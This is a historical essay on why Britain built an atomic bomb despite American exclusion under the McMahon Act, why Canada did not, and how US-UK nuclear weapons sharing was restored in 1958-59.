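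Roger Makins, who spent years negotiating with the Americans, touched on two of these in a later interview, WGBH's *McMahon Act and the Sharing of Nuclear Information*. He called the bomb a natural and even inevitable step for a country that had just won a war and was at the center of the Commonwealth. He also recalled that Britain had once relied on getting American technical help and had to go ahead alone when it became clear that none was coming. The two points are compatible, since Britain may have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did, while their refusal determined how it had to make one.

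### The case that Britain would have built one anyway

Margaret Gowing, the official historian, thought the decision to build a bomb "emerged" from general assumptions, chiefly that Britain was a great power and that great powers had to have the major new weapons. Wheeler (1988), in *The Roles Played by the British Chiefs of Staff Committee*, quotes Gowing's judgment that the decision was not a response to an immediate military threat but "something fundamentalist and almost instinctive." Richard Rosecrance, a historian of British defense, thought a British bomb was already a certainty when the war ended. According to History News Network, British governments have kept the bomb while changing their arguments for it. Michael Quinlan, a former Ministry of Defence official, called these arguments "a set of rationales to clothe that gut decision."

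Much of the evidence from before August 1946 supports Gowing. Brown regards Britain as the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb, because Churchill and the chiefs of staff had accepted the MAUD Committee's recommendation by September 1941. In 1944 Groves suggested that Britain was too exposed to attack to hold any bombs. British officials in Washington replied that Britain needed some under its own control, ready for immediate use. In October 1945 the chiefs of staff warned that delaying the British program to wait for international control might prove fatal.

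That December, when GEN 75 approved the plutonium reactor, Attlee said that the number of reactors would depend on how many bombs the government thought necessary. The reactor therefore had a military purpose from the start. Two weeks later, the chiefs of staff apparently told him that Britain needed hundreds of bombs rather than scores.

The Act also had little effect on the timing of the January 1947 decision. In September 1946 Perrin, Portal's deputy, pointed out that the government had never set a definite policy on making bombs. In November he wrote of a "tacit assumption" that Britain would make them and advised getting a ruling. When Penney was ready to start work, Portal gave Attlee several options, including not making bombs, but had no doubt that the government should reject that option.

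Roitto (2015), in *Dissenting Visions*, doubts that British policy was so settled. Roitto identifies five turning points in 1945 and 1946 and counts 150 occasions when Parliament referred to atomic energy, a subject in which Gowing thought it had taken no interest. In Roitto's account, officials steered Attlee's government away from open support for international control and toward secret cooperation with the Americans. But the government wanted that cooperation in order to get the bomb. Roitto's evidence suggests that the government reached its decision less smoothly than Gowing thought, but it doesn't make a British bomb seem much less likely.

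*Clement Attlee and the bomb* (Oxford University Press, 2015) attributes Britain's decision to build a bomb to the failure of international control and the growing Cold War, without mentioning the McMahon Act. This explanation fits Attlee less well than it fits the chiefs of staff, who wanted Britain to be ready for a possible war with the Soviet Union around 1957. On January 5, 1947, three days before the decision, Attlee attacked the chiefs' plan to bomb the Soviet Union from bases in the Middle East as a strategy of despair that would provoke Moscow instead of deterring it.

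Explaining the decision later, Attlee said that without a bomb Britain would have been "entirely in the hands of the Americans." Sharing information would not have removed his fear of American isolation, because the United States could have given Britain every plant design it wanted and still withdrawn from Europe.

### The case that exclusion was decisive

Britain did not at first expect to work alone. Truman recalled that, until the United Nations could control atomic energy, the British government in 1946 wanted the United States either to make atomic weapons available to Britain or to give it the data to start making its own. The United States did neither, and Truman refused Attlee's request in April, before the Act and almost nine months before Britain decided to build a bomb.

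Bevin then argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. Wheeler notes that this argument concerned relations with the United States far more than the Soviet threat, and that London saw the McMahon Act as a betrayal. The resentment had not faded by June 1947, when Bevin told an American diplomat that people in London felt Washington had not kept the Quebec and Hyde Park agreements, according to a telegram published by the U.S. State Department.

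American conduct may also have affected the size of the program. If Perrin was right, Bevin was still annoyed by his talk with Byrnes when he rescued the enrichment plant in October 1946. When the Americans finally offered real cooperation in 1949, Britain was prepared to merge its weapon program with theirs for three years. It might have accepted a similar offer in 1946, before it had spent much money.

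This case has some weaknesses. Truman was summarizing the British position ten years later. In the messages he quotes, Attlee asked for information and a fair division of material, but not for finished bombs. He wanted the information for plants of the kind GEN 75 had already approved. Arneson lists Britain's decision to start a production program among the changes that unsettled the wartime relationship. News of Britain's plutonium reactors also made American officials more reluctant to share, so the British program partly caused the American refusal.

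Bevin's objection to a monopoly is also ambiguous. Even if the Americans had shared all their knowledge, only they would have had atomic bombs until another country built one, so sharing would have ended the monopoly only by helping Britain build its own.

The 1949 talks are a better guide to what the British would have accepted, because full exchange was on offer. Within a month the British gave up much of the complete weapon program they had first proposed. They were evidently willing to trade some independence for access, but they did not agree to stop for good.

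### The bomb as a way back in

Britain might also have built the bomb largely to persuade the Americans to resume nuclear cooperation. *Stalking Horses* comes close to this view, describing a program that GEN 75 wanted in order to restore British prestige and prove the country's military worth to Washington.

Wheeler argues more broadly that Attlee and Bevin wanted the bomb mainly for influence over American policy. Peter Hennessy, in his study for the British Academy, likewise considers the bomb at least as much a political weapon as a military one. He compares it to an insurance certificate in case the United States withdrew its nuclear protection, and suggests that it might also have made Britain better able to restrain the Americans in a crisis. Britain could have wanted this influence and insurance even if the Americans had never cut off information.

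The British wanted to be readmitted. Makins remembered almost continuous negotiations for nearly ten years. Early in 1947 he asked Acheson to say that the United States did not object to the British program and, if possible, to give it a blessing. According to the State Department record, he was worried by a general impression that the Americans were cool or even hostile toward it.

Britain also made sacrifices for the sake of cooperation. When Congress slightly relaxed the Act in 1951, Lord Cherwell, who was back in government as Churchill's adviser, complained that Britain had delayed its own program and abandoned a third reactor after laying the foundations, all for a "meagre result." He was angry and may have exaggerated, but a government that cared only about independence would probably have finished the reactor.

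But the hope of readmission does not explain why the program began. When GEN 75 approved the reactor in December 1945, the Combined Policy Committee had just ordered a draft of a new sharing agreement, so ministers still had reason to expect American help. Building plants was also not an obvious way to please Washington, and in 1946 it had the opposite effect.

History of Government concludes that Britain did not decide to build a bomb only for prestige or in the hope of American cooperation, which seems right. The wish for readmission better explains why Britain adjusted its program to suit the talks after 1947. Its importance as an original motive is easy to exaggerate because the Americans did readmit Britain in 1958, after it had shown that it could make bombs.

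### What would have had to be different

Very little would have changed without the McMahon Act alone, because the United States had stopped most of its sharing with Britain before Congress passed it. A fair comparison has to replace the Act with a different American policy.

If the Americans had accepted the draft agreement of February 1946 and kept sharing nuclear information, Britain would almost certainly have built a bomb, probably a year or two sooner than it did. The sharing might not have lasted, though. Fuchs would still have been working at Harwell, and his arrest in 1950 would have alarmed Congress even more if the British had been receiving the latest American designs. By then Britain would probably have had a working plutonium reactor and could have continued without further help.

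**A supply of finished bombs** was the offer most likely to keep Britain from making its own, at least for some years. In 1949 Attlee's government was willing to take American bombs in exchange for plutonium. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was unsure that Britain needed its own bomb program. He thought it should have "the art rather than the article," the ability to make bombs without necessarily making them. Cherwell soon persuaded him not to rely entirely on the United States.

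The difficulty, as in the 1949 talks, was who would control the bombs. Even without the Act, an American government in the 1940s would have been unlikely to give another country atomic bombs to use as it pleased.

Attlee's fear of American isolation suggests that a firm security guarantee from the United States might have changed Britain's decision to build a bomb. Britain continued with the bomb after the United States joined NATO in 1949, but this is a weak test because the Windscale reactors were already under construction and the treaty did not specifically promise to defend Britain with nuclear weapons. A nuclear guarantee in 1946 would have given Dalton and Cripps a stronger argument against spending money on a bomb.

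In comments published by the British Academy, Quinlan wondered why British governments had questioned their nuclear status more often than the other four recognized nuclear powers had. He suspected that Britain had lacked the special national needs that drove the others, or had felt them less strongly. If so, the British decision may have been less certain than Gowing's word "instinctive" suggests.

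But a guarantee would not have eased the opposite worry, that the Americans might use the bomb rashly, which sent Attlee to Washington in 1950. It also would not have removed the pressure at home. Field Marshal Montgomery, the head of the army, later claimed that he and the other service chiefs had threatened to resign over Attlee's plans for the Middle East. Wheeler finds no evidence that the chiefs forced Attlee to build the bomb or that he tried to stop it, but thinks they would very likely have threatened to resign if he had tried. A guarantee would probably have made the program smaller or slower without ending it.

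### What exclusion changed

American exclusion therefore probably did not determine whether Britain built a bomb, and the McMahon Act by itself almost certainly did not. Exclusion did delay the bomb, mainly because British engineers had to work out how to build and run the plants themselves. Makins recalled that when the two countries compared their weapon work after 1958, the British had kept up in basic science and were ahead in some respects, but were "lagging miles behind" in engineering. They would have been behind anyway because the American program was so much larger, but full access would have narrowed the gap.

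The main effect of exclusion was to make Britain's program more independent. With American help, Britain could have copied proven designs and perhaps put some of its plants in Canada. British officials considered building a plutonium reactor overseas but rejected the idea, partly because it would have seemed to confirm the American objection that a plant in Britain would be vulnerable to attack.

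The program was still far from self-sufficient. *Stalking Horses* distinguishes dependence on resources that other states control from what it calls sensitivity, which is low when a state can easily replace what a partner withholds. Britain reduced its sensitivity to American knowledge by building its own plants and training its own engineers. But giving up uranium in the 1948 modus vivendi made it more exposed to a joint purchasing agency that the Americans dominated.

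Britain's effort to be independent was also partly self-defeating. Ministry of Works officials blamed delays at Harwell on a requirement to use British goods, and the local member of Parliament suggested importing equipment, including Belgian mine ventilators.

Harwell also depended on the Canadian reactor site at Chalk River for several years, which caused some resentment in Ottawa. C. D. Howe, the minister responsible for atomic energy, complained that Britain insisted on having its own program but needed a great deal of help from North America to carry it out. He said Canada's atomic facilities had practically become an experimental laboratory and design office for the British plant.

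## Canada's decision not to build a bomb

Canada is the closest comparison with Britain. It had been a partner in the wartime project, the McMahon Act applied to it in the same way, and it had its own uranium and a working reactor before Britain had either. But it never built a bomb, and its government seems hardly to have considered it.

### What Howe told Parliament

On December 5, 1945, C. D. Howe, the minister responsible for atomic energy, answered a question about the bomb in the House of Commons. Some writers have taken his answer as evidence that the cabinet had decided against a Canadian bomb. Sisto (1997), in *Canada and the Nuclear Arms Race*, dates the decision to a cabinet meeting on November 17, the day after Mackenzie King signed the memorandum on cooperation in Washington. Sisto says ministers discussed the subject at length.

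In *The curious tale of the dog that did not bark*, Urban (2013) finds no evidence that the cabinet ever weighed the costs and benefits of a bomb. Urban relies partly on the historian Brian Buckley, who reviewed the records of the cabinet and its defense committee and concluded that people had misread both the November meeting and Howe's answer.

Howe's later remarks support this view. In June 1946 he told the Commons that Canada had "sufficient skill to design and produce the bomb if we wished to," according to *Canada Could Make Bomb* (1946), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Press. In TIME's *The Dominion*, which is apparently about the same debate, he doubts that Canada's ordnance staff would make one, but adds that this "will be up to the military forces." Howe would hardly have left the choice to the military if the cabinet had ruled out a bomb seven months earlier.

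The army did raise the subject once, in late 1945, when its deputy chief of staff commissioned a report on what the bomb meant for army planning. A covering note warned that the United States might stay neutral in some future war, and that "us or the UK" urgently needed to know how to make the weapon. Attlee also feared American isolation, but for the note's author a British bomb would have been good enough. The chief of staff apparently sent the report to the defense minister and recommended a high-level committee to consider it. Urban finds no sign that anyone set one up.

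### The reactors at Chalk River

The first reactor outside the United States, ZEEP (Zero Energy Experimental Pile), started at Chalk River, Ontario, on September 5, 1945. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Canada's historical role in developing nuclear weapons* (2012) describes it as a small prototype, built to show that natural uranium and heavy water could sustain a chain reaction and that the design could produce plutonium. Canada could supply both materials itself. Its uranium came from Great Bear Lake in the far north and was refined at Port Hope, Ontario, and its heavy water came from Trail, British Columbia.

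The much larger NRX (National Research Experimental) reactor followed in 1947 and was for a time the most powerful in the world. A laboratory at Chalk River extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel until 1954. Britain's first plutonium reactor did not start until October 1950, so Canada led Britain in producing fissile material for about three years.

Canada was much further behind in weapon design. Urban writes that by 1945 its scientists had overcome all of the theoretical obstacles to a bomb and many of the technical ones. That seems too generous, since even Penney's team in Britain, with its Los Alamos veterans, needed several years. Howe admitted that nobody in Canada knew how the Americans made their bombs, and he counted only 30 men in the country qualified to follow the whole process of atomic energy. Canada could probably have built a bomb during the 1950s, but it would have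 had to create a weapons establishment almost from nothing.

Howe had not tried to get the missing knowledge. In August 1945 he said that Canada could have had complete details of the bomb but had decided not to ask, for security reasons, according to the Evening Post's *Atomic Blast* (1945). He was probably being wishful about what Canada could have had, since General Groves had refused to tell the Montreal laboratory anything about American plutonium production. In June 1946 Howe explained that Canada made a point of not asking for anything it was likely to be refused. If it asked how to make a bomb, he expected the Americans to reply, "find out for yourselves."

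The McMahon Act hurt Canada less than Britain. Canada lost some technical help at Chalk River, but it had not requested most of the information the Act withheld.

### Protection by geography

The Americans could not abandon Canada as easily as Attlee feared they might abandon Europe. The shortest route for a Soviet bomber to most American cities crossed the Arctic and then Canada, so the United States had to defend Canadian airspace to defend its own.

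Roosevelt had promised in 1938 that Americans would "not stand idly by" if another empire threatened Canadian soil. King replied within days that Canada would not let an enemy cross Canadian territory to reach the United States. By the 1950s the two countries were building lines of radar stations across northern Canada, which the Americans needed for early warning of an attack.

In 1960 the political scientist James Eayrs argued that Canada could afford its own nuclear weapons but that they were "wholly unnecessary," because any atomic attack on North America would bring American retaliation. Sisto, who quotes him, regards this protection as one of the two main reasons Canada did not build a bomb. Sisto also cites a 1974 poll in which 77 percent of Americans favored sending forces to defend Canada from attack, compared with 39 percent for western Europe. The poll was taken too late to explain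 what ministers thought in 1945, but it suggests that the American commitment to Canada was unusually strong.

Protection from the Soviet Union cannot fully explain Canada's decision in 1945, when the Soviet Union had no bomb, most of the radar stations did not exist, and Canada faced no serious threat. By the time it did, its defenses were closely tied to American ones, so ministers never had a pressing military reason to start a program.

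Urban also asks why Canada did not seek a bomb to counter the United States, the only country that could realistically have invaded it. Urban concedes that the idea sounds a little absurd, but some theories of international relations predict that a weak state next to a very strong one will take any chance to even the balance. As recently as 1903, Theodore Roosevelt had threatened to send troops in a dispute over the Alaskan boundary. Urban argues that trade, migration and two world wars had since built so much trust that Canadian leaders no longer saw the United States as a military threat.

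This is plausible, though hard to prove from the fact that nobody discussed the matter. King also did not fully trust the Americans. According to Sisto, he believed their long-range plan was to absorb Canada, and he would have preferred to stay closer to Britain. He presumably expected them to do this through economic and political pressure, against which a bomb would have been useless.

Some Canadians have recently begun to reconsider this decision. *Canada Once Had Nukes. We Might Need to Bring Them Back*, in The Walrus, reports that a former chief of the defense staff wants to keep Canada's "options open" on a nuclear deterrent, as confidence in the United States declines. The NATO Association of Canada thinks the country has the technical knowledge but almost no political or legal ability to use it. The debate fits the view that Canadian restraint depended on trusting the Americans.

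### Cost, status and the civil program

The Canadian government wanted to cut military spending after the war and pay for popular social programs. A bomb would have made both harder, but Canada could have afforded one. Urban notes that Canada later spent two and a half times the cost of the Manhattan Project on rearming for the Korean War. Cost probably mattered because ministers did not feel threatened and saw little use for a bomb.

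Urban also points to a chance to get bombs cheaply. In 1951 Gordon Arneson of the State Department suggested to Omond Solandt, the head of Canada's Defence Research Board, that Canada might like to have American bombs stored on its territory for its own use. Solandt was not sure Arneson was serious, and the government does not seem to have followed up. But the McMahon Act barred the United States from giving fissile material to any foreign government, so Arneson could not have carried out the offer without help from Congress. Canada's apparent failure to follow up is therefore only weak evidence that it did not want the weapons.

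A clearer difference between the two countries was their status. British ministers and officials assumed that a great power had to have the bomb, and Canada did not claim to be a great power. It owed its seat on the Combined Policy Committee to Churchill, who told King in a letter of August 11, 1943, listed by the Churchill Archives Centre (1943), that he proposed to have Roosevelt invite Howe to join.

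Sisto goes further and argues that Canada gained prestige by refusing the bomb, because refusal showed its independence from Washington. Howe's 1946 boast that Canada was perhaps the only country not "subservient" to the United States over the bomb was about its ability to make one rather than its refusal to. Pride in renunciation came later, as when Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau told the United Nations in 1978 that Canada had "renounced the production of nuclear weapons," according to the Canadian Pugwash Group's *Canada and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*. By then the choice was more than thirty years old, so prestige looks more like a benefit of it than a cause.

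Some Canadian leaders also disliked the weapon itself. King called it a "Frankenstein" that could destroy civilization, and Lester Pearson, who ran foreign policy from 1948, held similar views. This may have discouraged colleagues from proposing a Canadian bomb while King was in office. Canada still assisted the British program, and in the fall of 1947 some powerful Canadians wanted to produce weapons jointly with Britain and the United States.

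The men who ran the Canadian program had aims other than a bomb. C. J. Mackenzie, the engineer who headed the National Research Council, recalled that the government had accepted the Montreal laboratory mainly because atomic energy would obviously matter to society and the economy in the long run. Legion Magazine quotes him as saying that Canada was getting in "on the ground floor" of a great technology for the first time. He never expected the work to be finished in time for the war. *Creating a Canadian Profession* (Johnston, 2009) describes the council as used to solving industrial problems, with engineers and scientists working side by side. After 1946 Chalk River concentrated on medical and industrial uses.

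Mackenzie was speaking with hindsight, but his account fits what the program did. It also helps explain why Canada complained less than Britain about American secrecy. The fields open to exchange under the 1948 modus vivendi closely matched the interests of Chalk River, where British scientists also worked. A bomb program would have needed information that the Americans were withholding, and might have endangered the exchanges Canada already had.

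The Canadian case makes it hard to argue that exclusion alone drives a capable ally to build a bomb. But Canada differed from Britain in its protection, its ambitions and its need for American weapon data, so comparing the two countries cannot show how much each difference mattered. Protection probably mattered most, because without it Canada would have found it much harder to settle for a civil program.

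### Plutonium for American bombs

Canada's program was less peaceful than its leaders suggested. In early 1951 Howe announced plans for another reactor at Chalk River and expected sales of plutonium and isotopes to make the site pay for itself, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *New Canadian Pile* (1951). Between 1959 and 1964 Canada sold the United States used fuel containing about 252 kilograms of plutonium. The Americans processed it at their Savannah River plant in South Carolina and mixed it into their weapons program's stocks. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, so by weight this was enough for about forty such bombs.

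Urban puts Canadian uranium exports for American weapons at $1.37 billion between 1947 and 1962, and by the end of the 1950s uranium was the country's leading mineral export. In 1965 the government decided to export nuclear materials only for peaceful purposes. American military demand had been falling since 1959, so the policy cost Canada much less in lost sales than it would have a decade earlier.

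### American warheads in Canadian service

The US Air Force sent between 11 and 15 atomic bombs to Goose Bay, Labrador, in the summer of 1950, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and Nuclear Weapons*. Canadian forces later received warheads for their own use under a dual-key arrangement, which meant that neither country could use them without the other. The United States kept custody of the warheads, as its law required, and would release them in an emergency for Canadians to fire or drop.

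*Understanding Reneging* (Majnemer, 2021) lists four weapon systems. Two served with NATO in Europe and two with NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that defended North American airspace.

| System | Based in | Task | End of nuclear role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest John rocket | West Germany | Striking ground targets | By 1972 |
| CF-104 Starfighter aircraft | West Germany | Striking ground targets | By 1972 |
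| Bomarc missile | Canada | Shooting down bombers | By 1972 |
| CF-101 Voodoo aircraft with Genie rockets | Canada | Shooting down bombers | 1984 |

At the peak, the United States set aside between 250 and 450 warheads for Canadian use.

Prime Minister John Diefenbaker, a Conservative, had agreed to this in principle. In February 1959 he told the Commons that the new defensive weapons would reach their full potential only with nuclear warheads, and his government bought all four systems. He then put off an agreement with Washington for years. Majnemer thinks he was afraid of strengthening the growing antinuclear movement and the Liberal opposition, which was against the warheads. His foreign minister, Howard Green, was also against them. When talks made progress in the fall of 1962, Diefenbaker wanted the warheads for Canada, or some essential part of them, to stay in the United States until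 an emergency.

In January 1963 Pearson, now the Liberal leader, reversed his party's position and argued that Canada should keep its promises and take the warheads. The State Department publicly accused Diefenbaker of going back on his commitments, and his government fell in early February. Diefenbaker ran a nationalist campaign in the election that followed, vowing that Canada would not become a "nuclear ammunition dump." A Gallup poll that March found 58 percent of Canadians in favor of nuclear arms for their forces and 38 percent against. Pearson won narrowly and signed an agreement with the United States later that year.

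Even with feelings about sovereignty running high, the parties argued over American warheads. A Canadian bomb would have addressed the complaint about dependence, but it was not at issue between them. Canada had accepted the kind of reliance on American weapons that Attlee's government had tried to limit in 1949.

Trudeau succeeded Pearson in 1968 and announced the following year that Canada would give up its nuclear role in NATO. The American defense secretary, Melvin Laird, warned that this might be "disastrous" if other allies copied it, but the United States did not retaliate. In Canada, 64 percent of the public approved of the cuts. According to the Diefenbaker Canada Centre's *The Nuclear Question in Canada*, the country had already ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 1969, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons of its own.

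The Voodoos kept their nuclear rockets longer because Canada had no replacement aircraft until the 1980s. Colbourn and Sayle's *Canada Has a Nuclear History, Too, Eh?* quotes Canadian diplomatic talking points from 1982 that said the country was "not now and never has been a nuclear power." The last American warheads left Canadian service in 1984.

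## How nuclear sharing with Britain was restored, 1954 to 1959, and how it works now

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, thought the McMahon Act put unreasonable restrictions on America's NATO allies. He had recently commanded NATO's forces in Europe and knew the problem from the allies' side. According to Brown, he wanted to amend the law, but Lewis Strauss, his adviser on atomic affairs, was less willing. Strauss had opposed much of the sharing with Britain since 1948, and Congress guarded its powers over atomic secrets. Eisenhower needed more than five years and two changes in the law to restore the exchange of weapon designs.

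### The 1954 Act and the agreements of 1955

NATO was planning to use American atomic weapons against a Soviet invasion, but American officers could tell allied commanders very little about them. In August 1954 the U.S. Congress replaced the McMahon Act with a new Atomic Energy Act. Allies could now receive the restricted data they needed to draw up defense plans, train their forces and judge what an enemy could do with atomic weapons. They could learn the size, weight, yield and effects of American bombs, as long as this revealed nothing important about the design of the nuclear parts. The new Act also allowed exchanges on civil reactors. It still barred sharing other data on how to design or make a weapon, and barred giving allies fissile material for weapons.

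Britain signed two agreements with the United States on June 15, 1955, one on military information and one on civil uses. The military agreement was useful because the Royal Air Force needed the dimensions of American bombs to adapt its aircraft to carry them. But Britain got no special treatment under the new law for having tested its own bomb. In 1957 Eisenhower approved an agreement to share restricted data with Australia, which had no bomb program.

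The administration then tried to share more with Britain by interpreting the 1954 Act broadly. In January 1956 the attorney general, Herbert Brownell, ruled that it allowed the United States to give Britain information on submarine reactors, and in June the two governments amended their civil agreement accordingly. On July 27 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1956) voted unanimously to tell Eisenhower that it was "seriously disturbed" by Brownell's interpretation. Its chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, accepted that officials had negotiated in good faith. Anderson (1956) also made an exception for "package power" reactors, small plants that had civilian uses.

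In 1948 the Joint Committee had let an equally generous reading of the law pass. This time it objected, and Eisenhower, though sympathetic, could not restore the exchange without new legislation. He resented this, and in 1960 he told his advisers that he considered the powers the Act gave the committee unconstitutional, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*.

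### Britain's hydrogen bomb

In July 1954 Churchill's cabinet decided to build a hydrogen bomb. In such a weapon, a fission bomb sets off a second stage in which light atoms fuse and release far more energy. The United States had already tested one, and the Soviet Union had tested a different type of thermonuclear weapon in August 1953.

British ministers feared that the Americans might start a nuclear war in which Soviet bombs would destroy British cities. In Brown's account, a hydrogen bomb seemed the only way to restrain the United States while deterring the Soviet Union. Churchill also told his colleagues that Britain needed the most modern nuclear weapons to keep its influence as a world power. The government kept its decision to build the bomb secret until it published a defense paper in February 1955. The French writer Raymond Aron, whom Hennessy quotes in his British Academy study,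 thought Britain was seeking a "certificate of grandeur."

In the first tests, in the Pacific in May and June 1957, two-stage devices yielded about 300 and 200 kilotons, well short of the megaton (1,000 kilotons) their designers wanted. Norman Dombey and Eric Grove later argued that Britain had been bluffing and had not yet exploded a true hydrogen bomb. Other historians, who have used the official records, think the devices were thermonuclear but worked poorly. On November 8 a redesigned device yielded 1.8 megatons, and in April 1958 another yielded about three.

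The tests cannot fully explain Eisenhower's promise to ask Congress for a new law. He made it in October 1957, two weeks before the first fully successful test, though he may have expected Britain to succeed. The later tests probably mattered more in 1958, when Congress was deciding which allies deserved weapon designs and American scientists were deciding how much to tell them.

### From Suez to Sputnik

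Military cooperation was growing by the summer of 1956. The US Air Force had decided to share some of its target plans with the Royal Air Force, which was getting its first jet bombers for atomic weapons. The two governments had also tentatively agreed to base American Thor missiles in Britain. Talks stopped that fall when Britain and France attacked Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal. The United States refused to support them, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, hinted at nuclear retaliation.

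Harold Macmillan, a wartime friend of Eisenhower's, became prime minister in January 1957, and the two men met in Bermuda in March. *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Following the Bermuda Conference* (Eisenhower and Macmillan, 1957) describes their talks as having the "freedom and frankness permitted to old friends." The Americans also had a practical reason to repair relations after Suez, because their intercontinental missiles were not ready and the shorter-range Thor could reach the Soviet Union only from bases in or near Europe. The reconciliation was necessary for any agreement, but it mostly returned the two governments to where they had been in the summer of 1956.

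On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could probably also carry a warhead to the United States. A few days later, Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower, "What are we going to do about these Russians?" and suggested that Britain and the United States pool their efforts. Macmillan played down the Windscale reactor fire, which broke out at almost the same time, partly because he feared a full account would make Congress less willing to trust Britain with atomic secrets. Strauss happened to pass through London that month, and British officials won him over.

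Macmillan arrived in Washington on October 23. The next day he and Eisenhower told their aides to start pooling atomic and rocket resources at once, according to The Harvard Crimson's *America Britain to Pool Atomic Rocket* (1957). In their closing declaration, printed in Hansard (1957), they called national self-sufficiency out of date. Eisenhower also promised to ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act. Macmillan called the full exchange of nuclear technology "the great prize."

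Even then, Eisenhower did not mean to share everything. He told Macmillan on October 24 that about four applications of atomic weapons were too secret to pool until he was satisfied that the Soviets already knew about them. He thought they probably knew about two. The two leaders also initialed a memorandum of understanding, which was still secret when the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1957) appeared. At the same meeting, Eisenhower asked American ambassadors to explain that closer cooperation would serve all the allies, but the law that followed gave most of them much less than it gave Britain.

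Sputnik best explains why the change came when it did. Eisenhower had wanted to share more for years, and NATO had needed atomic information since before 1954, but the Joint Committee had blocked a modest extension as recently as July 1956. Sputnik made American secrecy seem less valuable and the help of allied scientists more valuable. Britain's own bombs, rather than Sputnik, were probably the decisive reason Congress opened American weapon designs to Britain alone.

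The prospect of a ban on nuclear tests also helped restore sharing. Britain would need American data more if it stopped testing, and it was unlikely to accept a ban that left its designs years behind. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, argued that the United States should not change its disarmament proposals until it was sure of the new atomic law.

### The condition of "substantial progress"

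Eisenhower signed the amendment to the Atomic Energy Act on July 2, 1958. Dulles had told Macmillan in June that it was satisfactory "though not quite what we had wanted," according to a State Department record of their talks. Congress let the president offer more help to any ally that was making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defense, but reserved the most valuable help for allies that had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons."

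| What the United States could provide | Did the ally need to have made substantial progress? |
|---|---|
| Data for defense plans, training and compatible delivery systems | No |
| Military reactors, such as those for submarines, with their fuel and designs | No |
| Parts of a delivery system that involved restricted data | No, but they could not significantly help the ally make warheads |
| Data on the design and manufacture of warheads | Yes |
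| Non-nuclear parts of warheads | Yes |
| Fissile material for warheads | Yes |
| Complete nuclear weapons | Not available to any ally |

The Act let an ally without a weapon program buy parts of a delivery system only if they would not significantly improve its ability to make warheads. An ally with an advanced program could also receive warhead designs and fissile material, provided they were necessary to improve its ability to make warheads.

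The Act did not define "substantial progress", but the Joint Committee explained in its report on the bill that theoretical knowledge and a few tests would not be enough. It expected an ally to be able to make a variety of weapons by itself, with its own laboratories, factories and test site. Britain was the only ally that met this standard. France, still a year and a half from its first test, was left out.

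Congress sensibly used the condition to help a country that already had the bomb without creating new nuclear powers, and there was little point in withholding designs that Britain could eventually work out itself. But the condition also meant that an ally could get American help with warheads only after it had largely managed without that help. American officials had treated Britain's plans for plutonium plants as a reason to refuse information in 1946, yet by 1958 the finished plants helped qualify Britain to receive it.

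Building a bomb was not a reliable way to win American help. Britain also had long-standing ties with American scientists and officers, bases the Americans wanted, and a prime minister whom the president liked. Macmillan described the relationship to President Kennedy in 1962 as "a kind of founder company," according to the National Security Archive (1962). Another ally could meet the technical condition and still be refused, because the president had to decide that each exchange would promote American security without unreasonable risk. Congress could also reject an agreement, normally within 60 days, but in 1958 it shortened the period to 30 so that the British agreement could take effect before the session ended.

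### What Britain obtained

British and American representatives signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on July 3, 1958, a day after the amendment became law. It came into force on August 4 and absorbed the military exchanges from the 1955 agreements. The full text is in the UK Government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958).

Each country would give the other classified information on weapons when the sender judged it necessary to improve the recipient's ability to design and make them. The United States would also allow an American company to sell Britain one complete submarine reactor plant, with the information needed to build and run such plants. It would sell Britain enriched uranium to fuel the plant for ten years.

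Under the agreement, neither country could transfer a complete nuclear weapon. Britain could not pass American information to a third country without American consent, much as under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. It could use what it received only for defense plans "in the mutual interests of the two countries." On paper, this restricted Britain from using weapons based on American help for purely national purposes, although the agreement did not say who would decide whether a use served both countries' interests.

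The agreement also left each government to decide what it could safely send, so neither had to share any particular secret. With a year's notice, either could end the exchange of information after ten years or at the end of any later five-year period.

The 1958 agreement did not cover parts or fissile material for weapons until the two governments amended it in May 1959. The UK Government's *Amendment to the Agreement for Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy* (1959) added Article III bis, which allowed Britain to buy non-nuclear parts for nuclear weapons and, until the end of 1969, allowed each country to transfer fissile material to the other. Macmillan told the Commons that Britain could now buy components of weapons and weapon systems "other than the actual warheads" (Hansard (1959)).

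These terms were much better than the American offer of December 1949, because Britain got the designs without having to limit its plants or rely on American factories for its bombs. Britain's successful tests were a large part of the reason, but the Americans also had less to protect, because the Soviet Union had since built its own hydrogen bombs.

### What American scientists found in 1958

The first two exchanges took place in Washington on August 25 to 27 and in Albuquerque on September 15 to 17. The Atomic Energy Commission's partly censored *Quarterly Progress Report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1958) summarizes them. In Washington, the Americans described the weapons they were producing or would soon produce, including their size, yield, mechanical design and fissile material content. The British gave comparable information, then described two small and "rather sophisticated"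 fission devices, one of which they had already tested.

In Albuquerque the Americans gave the British blueprints and specifications for several warheads, including the Mark 28 hydrogen bomb and the XW-47, which they were developing for submarine missiles. The British described their high-yield fission bomb, a 2,200-pound hydrogen bomb, a planned 1,500-pound version and a proposed nuclear shell six inches across. They also described two boosted weapons, in which a little fusion fuel increases the yield of a fission bomb. Eric Younson, a member of the British delegation, recalled that the Americans called a recess after hearing about some of this work.

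The commission concluded that Britain was advanced in both fission and thermonuclear weapons. The two-stage devices Britain had tested were at the level of American knowledge in about 1954 or 1955, which put Britain three or four years behind. On one subject, whose name the censors removed, British knowledge was equal to or somewhat better than American knowledge in 1956.

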